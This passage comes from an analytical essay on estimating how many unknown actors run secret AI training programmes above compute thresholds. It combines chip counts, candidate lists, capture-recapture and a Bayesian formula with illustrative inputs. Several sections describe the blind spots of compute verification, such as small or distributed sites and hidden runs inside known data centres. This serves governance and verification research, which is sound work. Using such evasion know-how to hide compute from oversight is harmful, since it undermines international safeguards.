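The share of chips that the plan expects to escape is small by present standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The 1.5% left over in *Introducing Plan A* is close to the top of the supplement's interval, and about twice the share that its median implies if the world has 200 million H100e.

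At the end of 2025, by contrast, about a million H100e, or 5% of the world total, might have remained unaccounted for even after further tracing. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China was 3.3% of the total, more than twice the top of the supplement's interval. These figures are compatible with the supplement, because it assumes a serious American effort to find the chips and smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers. But they show how much the supplement's estimate depends on that effort. Even if nobody smuggled another chip, the 660,000 H100e already in China would exceed the scenario's 500,000, although many of the smuggled chips would be wearing out by 2029.

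Because the standard is "unambiguous evidence", the supplement would count a diversion as successful even if American officials had strong suspicions about it, as they do about Megaspeed.

#### What critics dispute

Several readers doubted that the covert project would be so slow. One asked why it should take more than ten years to do what the leading companies had been about to do in one, when it could read all their published methods. The team replied that the project would have far less computing power and that the plan deliberately holds back new methods. Another reader asked what would stop the project from rediscovering forbidden methods. A much more efficient kind of AI could make the shortage of chips irrelevant. A team member answered that such leaps seem to be rare, since people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success.

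The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* likes the plan's openness but became more nervous about covert projects after reading it, because the case depends on "plausible, but uncertain guesses" about how much computing power such projects would need. The criticism seems fair. Magic's fiftyfold saving in pretraining shows that at least part of the work can take far less computing power, and a fiftyfold error in the estimate would matter far more than whether a project has 500,000 H100e or 1.5 million.

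Other readers thought the team worried too much. One put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, at least in a world frightened enough to dismantle its chip factories, and expected the other side to then bomb it. Fear of AI might also stop both governments from starting such a project. Another participant objected that each government would still gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the agreement allowed. Neither the 70% nor the team's figures come from a record of past detections. The team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the analysis could be improved considerably.

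Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers how quickly violations would be detected. Under the plan, each country keeps nearly all its data centres where the other can destroy them, and this threat deters cheating only if each side detects violations quickly and reliably. The median delay in the historical table is six years, which might be tolerable if a covert project needs more than a decade, but would be far too long if a better method shortened the project to two or three years.

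## Combining the evidence into a number

Estimating the number of actors requires combining the chip counts, searches and detection rates with some assumptions. The example in this section estimates how many unknown actors have a secret training programme under way in late 2026, at thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Nobody has measured several of the inputs, so their values are illustrative and marked as such. Readers can redo the arithmetic with other values on a pocket calculator.

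### Listing the candidates

The analyst starts with every organisation that might train a model of the chosen size, sorts them by type, and removes those that could not get enough chips, power, staff or money within a year. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires about 17,000 H100s, 30 megawatts, 15 to 150 technical staff, and either $45–60 million to use the equipment or more than ten times as much to buy it.

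Known developers go on a separate list because they cannot add to the number of unknown actors. At the lowest threshold, the chip supply barely limits how many undisclosed runs they could do. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) found that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 such runs a month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

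Who counts as a known developer depends on the compute threshold. Of the twelve companies on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, five are outside the public baseline of thirteen: Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia. These five are known developers at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but become candidates at 10^26, because none of their models on the list used much more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

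**Cloud and technology companies without a frontier model** usually have the chips and the power but may lack people who have trained a large model. Tesla's 120,000 H100e could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. A run of 10^27 would take about 140 days and every chip Tesla has, so the analyst has to decide whether to count Tesla as capable of a run that size. There is no sign that Tesla has tried either run.

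**State bodies in the United States and China** have the money and can classify the work. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Traceable purchases are more useful to a government with access to sales records than to an outsider, who may see only the first buyer. The 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers that C4ADS identified belong on the list.

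**Other states** are more often short of staff. Many of their "sovereign" data centres also belong to companies, so the same chips can be counted twice, once under the ministry and once under the company.

**Wealthy private groups** include hedge funds, family offices and some billionaires. High-Flyer shows that at least one such group should be counted, since it owned 10,000 A100s before DeepSeek was widely known. But few of these groups could hire a team without AI companies noticing the departures.

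Ruling out candidates one at a time can wrongly exclude some of them. Actors can rent chips and buildings, so a lack of hardware should not disqualify anyone who could pay a cloud company. Candidates can also work together. A cloud company without researchers and a government laboratory without chips would each fail the test alone, but together they might have everything they need.

The numbers in this table are illustrations, chosen to be roughly consistent with the evidence on chips and staff:

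| Type of candidate | Considered | Able at 10^25 | Able at 10^26 | Able at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and technology companies | 60 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| State bodies, US and China | 25 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Other states | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Wealthy private groups | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 25 | 5 |

Reasonable people could halve or double any of these totals. At 10^26 FLOP, a range of 10 to 40 capable actors seems fair.

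### Applying the resource ceiling

The analyst then checks whether there are enough chips for all these candidates to train at once. The roughly one million unaccounted-for H100e could supply 200 to 300 programmes at 10^25 FLOP, 20 to 30 at 10^26, or two or three at 10^27, including the chips each programme needs for experiments.

That ceiling applies only to programmes that use untraced chips. A cloud company that trained a model on its own machines would use none of the million untraced chips, because analysts have already attributed its machines to it. In the example, the state body is the only candidate at 10^27 that would probably need untraced chips, so the ceiling rules out no candidates. It hardly matters at the lower thresholds either, because there would be enough untraced chips for all or nearly all of the candidates. The ceiling is more useful at the end, as a check on the result.

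### Comparing lists to find what both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go, then catching a second batch and seeing how many have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for lists of anything:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of entries on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose two research groups separately compile lists of large data centres in a region. One list has 40 sites, the other has 30, and 24 sites are on both. The first group found 24 of the second group's 30 sites, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the sites, there are 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different sites between them, which would leave four on neither.

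The estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent, and lists of data centres rarely are, because their compilers read the same newspapers and each other's databases. Copying makes both lists look more complete than they are. Suppose the second group had copied 12 of the 24 shared entries from the first. Without those entries, its list has 18 sites, 12 of them shared, and the formula gives 40 × 18 ÷ 12 = 60 sites, which leaves 14 unlisted instead of four.

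Mismatched names cause the opposite error. One list may identify a site by its developer and the other by its tenant. If the analyst missed four of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60 with no new sites to justify it.

Both problems are manageable for ordinary data centres. An analyst can remove copied entries and compare coordinates instead of names, and a third, independent list would help measure how much of the overlap between the other two comes from copying. But the method still assumes that every site had some chance of being listed, and a secret site may have had almost none. If secret sites cannot appear on either list, the formula gives 50 whether there are none or a hundred.

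Lists of models have the same defect. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading developers, high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded open models. A model that nobody outside the organisation has used would not appear in any of these sources. Capture-recapture can therefore estimate how many poorly documented data centres or models exist, but not how many secret ones.

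### A formula for the unseen programmes

The alternative is to begin with a rough belief about how many programmes there are and adjust it for what the search found. This is a Bayesian estimate, and the version below has a simple formula:

expected number unseen = (a + k) × (1 − p) ÷ (b + p)

In this formula, *k* is the number of secret programmes that searchers have found, and *p* is the detection probability. The symbols *a* and *b* define a gamma prior, which describes the analyst's belief before the search. The analyst's best guess at that point is *a* ÷ *b* programmes. If that ratio stays the same, larger values of *a* and *b* mean more confidence in the guess.

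The formula multiplies (a + k) ÷ (b + p), the updated estimate of the expected total number of programmes, by (1 − p), the share of them that the search would have missed. It assumes that actors start programmes independently of one another, so that the actual number varies around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution.

Suppose that *a* = *b* = 1, which gives a prior guess of one programme, and that nobody has found any. If the search would have caught 80% of programmes, the expected number unseen is 1 × 0.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.11, and there is a 10% chance that at least one remains unseen. If it would have caught only 30%, the expected number is 1 × 0.7 ÷ 1.3 = 0.54, and the chance rises to 35%.

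#### How much the prior decides

The table gives the expected number of unseen programmes for four priors, again with none found:

| Prior guess | a | b | p = 0.8 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 programmes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 1 programme | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 5 programmes, low confidence | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 programmes, higher confidence | 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

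After a good search, all four analysts would agree that there is probably no unseen programme. A poor search changes their estimates little, so their disagreement comes from their different priors.

The formula also gives the relative weights of the prior and the search. A prior with *b* = 1 has the same weight as one perfect search of a similar world that found *a* programmes. A real search has weight *p*, which is at most 1. An analyst who sets *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.3 therefore gives their own opinion more than three times the weight of the evidence. That may be unavoidable, but the analyst should tell readers.

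Finding a secret programme raises the estimate of how many others there are, because a world in which searchers catch one probably contains more of them than a world in which they catch none. With *a* = 1, the first discovery doubles the estimate.

#### Choosing a prior

The candidate list is a better starting point than an arbitrary number. The analyst multiplies the number of capable actors by the share of them that would start a programme and keep it secret. The example uses an illustrative share of 10%. Most companies that train a strong model want to sell it or impress investors with it, and most states that build one want their citizens to know. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have better reasons for secrecy, but they can also buy a model that someone else has trained.

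With 25 capable actors at 10^26 FLOP, a 10% share gives a prior guess of 2.5 programmes. Setting *a* = 1 makes *b* = 0.4. Under this prior, small numbers are the most likely, but large ones are still possible.

Where there are no data, an analyst can at least collect several opinions. When Epoch AI projected how many models would pass various thresholds, it asked 13 of its staff for their 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile forecasts of two uncertain inputs. It then chose scenarios that roughly matched the average answer. An analyst could do the same for the share of capable actors with a secret programme, preferably asking people from several organisations, since colleagues tend to share assumptions.

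#### A simpler calculation, and a borrowed number

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a more direct method for secret nuclear programmes. It multiplies the rate at which states attempt them by the chance of missing each attempt, and adds up the result over the planning period. This sum is the expected number of missed programmes and can exceed one, although the paper calls it a probability. In the AI example, with 2.5 programmes and a 70% chance of missing each, this method would give 1.75. The Bayesian formula gives 1.0 because it also takes into account that nobody has found a programme yet.

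The paper's detection probability is harder to accept. The paper infers that about 10% of undeclared enrichment would escape international inspectors, because they aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. But the 90% is a target rather than a measured detection rate, and it applies to material that inspectors already track, whereas Iraq's calutrons were at undeclared sites. AI has no such inspections, yet applying the 90% to it would reduce the estimate at 10^26 FLOP from 1.0 to 0.08.

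### Combining the methods

No method is reliable alone, so the detection probability has to combine several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three independent methods each detect half of all programmes, the chance that all three miss a given programme is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they detect 87.5%.

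That figure depends on the three methods missing different programmes. If 40% of programmes are hidden in a way that defeats all three, each method must detect five-sixths of the other 60% to still detect half of all programmes. Together, the three find nearly all of that 60%, or just under 60% of all programmes. In the worst case, all three find the same half, so the second and third add nothing.

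Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to be largely independent, but they assumed an agreement that provides for inspectors and monitored chips. The methods available to outsiders today share several blind spots.

The most important factor is size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and has a lower public profile. Satellite images, leaks and paperwork therefore all become less likely to reveal it. Baker and colleagues add that a small enough fraction of the world's computing power may fall within the margin of error of any method. At the end of 2025, 17,000 H100e was less than 0.1% of the total.

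Splitting a programme among many small sites also weakens satellite, thermal and electrical searches at once. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid the registration and monitoring that compute governance relies on. A secret run inside a well-known commercial data centre would escape every method that looks for unknown buildings.

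Detection methods can also work better in combination. A rumour about a town and an unexplained cooling plant there might each convince nobody, but together they could expose a programme. Multiplying the miss rates treats the methods as independent, so it leaves out this effect. I know of no estimate of its size, but it seems unlikely to make up for the blind spots the methods share when programmes are small.

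For the example, suppose the methods would by now have exposed these shares of programmes (all illustrations):

| Method | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and electricity | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Chip purchases, rentals and filings | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Staff and leaks | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Together, if independent | 10% | 31% | 71% |

Past nuclear and biological programmes suggest a 34% chance of detection within three years, which is close to the middle column. The table's figures rise with the threshold because larger sites and purchases are harder to hide.

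### Results at three thresholds

The middle row of the next table uses the capable actors listed above, assumes that 10% of them have secret programmes, and uses rounded detection probabilities of 10%, 30% and 70%. The other two rows change both the share with secret programmes and the detection probabilities, which are the two least certain inputs. In the low case, 2% of capable actors have a secret programme, and the detection probabilities are 30%, 60% and 90%. In the high case, 30% have one, and the probabilities are 3%, 10% and 30%. All three cases assume that nobody has found a programme so far.

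Each cell gives the expected number of unseen programmes, followed by a range. If the inputs are right, the true number has at most a 5% chance of being above the range.

| Case | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 (0–3) | 0.15 (0–1) | 0.01 (0) |
| Middle | 4.5 (0–14) | 1.0 (0–4) | 0.11 (0–1) |
| High | 15 (0–47) | 3.9 (0–12) | 0.7 (0–3) |

In the middle case, the chance of at least one unseen programme is 82% at 10^25 FLOP, 50% at 10^26 and 10% at 10^27. At 10^26, the chance is 13% in the low case and 79% in the high case. An analyst could therefore reasonably call a secret programme of that size unlikely or probable, depending on the values they chose for two inputs that nobody has measured.

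The middle range of zero to four fits the earlier estimate of zero to five unknown actors renting enough computing power for a 10^26 run, since some of those actors would be using that power for something else.

The result for 10^25 FLOP needs the most caution because it depends more on one ambiguous news story than on any refinement of the chip count. The story concerns INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It had more than three times the computing power needed for a training run of that size, but nobody has shown that it carried one out. If it did, and if the run counts as a secret programme that searchers found, the middle estimate doubles to nine unseen programmes, with a 90% range of 1 to 23.

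The last check is whether the world has enough hardware for the estimated number of programmes. When Epoch AI added up the power its projected training runs would need in 2030, the totals for two of its three scenarios were unreasonably high, so it lowered the investment it had assumed. Here, 12 programmes at 10^26 FLOP would need 400,000 to 600,000 H100e, including experiments, which is about half of the million H100e unaccounted for. Three programmes at 10^27 FLOP would need 1.0 to 1.5 million. The top of that range is plausible only if some of the actors used chips already counted as theirs, or if the unaccounted-for stock has grown since 2025.

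### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle case at 10^26 FLOP, where the expected number is 1.0, and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Values tried | Expected number unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP | 0.11 to 4.5 |
| Share of capable actors with a secret programme | 2% to 30% | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Detection probability | 60% to 10% | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Number of capable actors | 10 to 40 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
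| Confidence in the prior (a, with the same guess) | 0.5 to 5 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Programmes already found | 0 to 1 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Unaccounted-for chips | 1 million to 300,000 H100e | 1.0 throughout |

The threshold affects the estimate far more than any other input does. Moving it from one end of its range to the other changes the estimate fortyfold. It is also the only input the analyst can choose freely, so two people who seem to disagree about secret programmes may only be using different thresholds.

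Researchers have put most of their effort into counting chips, but the chip count does not change the result here. Even 300,000 H100e could supply six to nine programmes of this size, more than the middle case expects. The stock would limit the result only if it fell below about 200,000. Chip counts matter more at 10^27 FLOP, and they would matter at 10^26 too if an agreement brought nearly all the world's chips under monitoring.

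A few dozen trials of detection would improve the estimate more than a more precise figure for Nvidia's sales. In each trial, researchers could ask a company to withhold all publicity about a new data centre, then measure how long outside analysts took to find it. The share of capable actors that choose secrecy is harder to study, because it depends on intentions.

### Reporting the result

Capable actors and active programmes need separate figures. The figures differ by a factor of 25 in the middle case at 10^26 FLOP, and a headline that confused them would either cause a panic or hide a real risk. Parshall makes a similar distinction for inspectors, who must establish that they know about all the chips that could train a model (completeness) and that the owners are using them as declared (correctness).

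A usable statement also gives the threshold, the date, the kind of secrecy and the list of known developers it adds to. For the middle case, it might read:

In December 2026, roughly 10 to 40 actors outside the thirteen known developers could carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. We estimate that zero to four of them have a secret programme of that size, with an even chance that none does. This estimate rests on our judgement that one in ten capable actors would start such a programme and that outsiders would have detected 30% of those programmes.

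People who see an expected number of 1.0 may conclude that there is one secret programme and start guessing whose it is, so it is worth also giving the even chance that there are none. The date matters because the world's stock of chips is growing quickly.

The most common mistake analysts make is to conclude from a lack of evidence that no programme exists. In the middle case at 10^26 FLOP, finding nothing only lowers the expected number of programmes from 2.5 to 1.0. The opposite mistake, which analysts made about Iraq in 2002, is to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment, but finding nothing can never raise the estimate in the formula.

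Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Megaspeed's missing chips, which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion, may be among the $3 billion of chips that seem to have reached China through Malaysia, so adding the two figures could overstate the total.

A subtler error is to treat ranges that share an input as independent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its intervals for different companies move together, because they all depend on how many chips Nvidia sold. Subtracting every company's lowest figure from the highest world total would leave a remainder larger than any single set of assumptions could produce.

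The columns of the results table also overlap. A programme above 10^27 FLOP is above 10^26 and 10^25 as well, so adding the three figures would count it three times.
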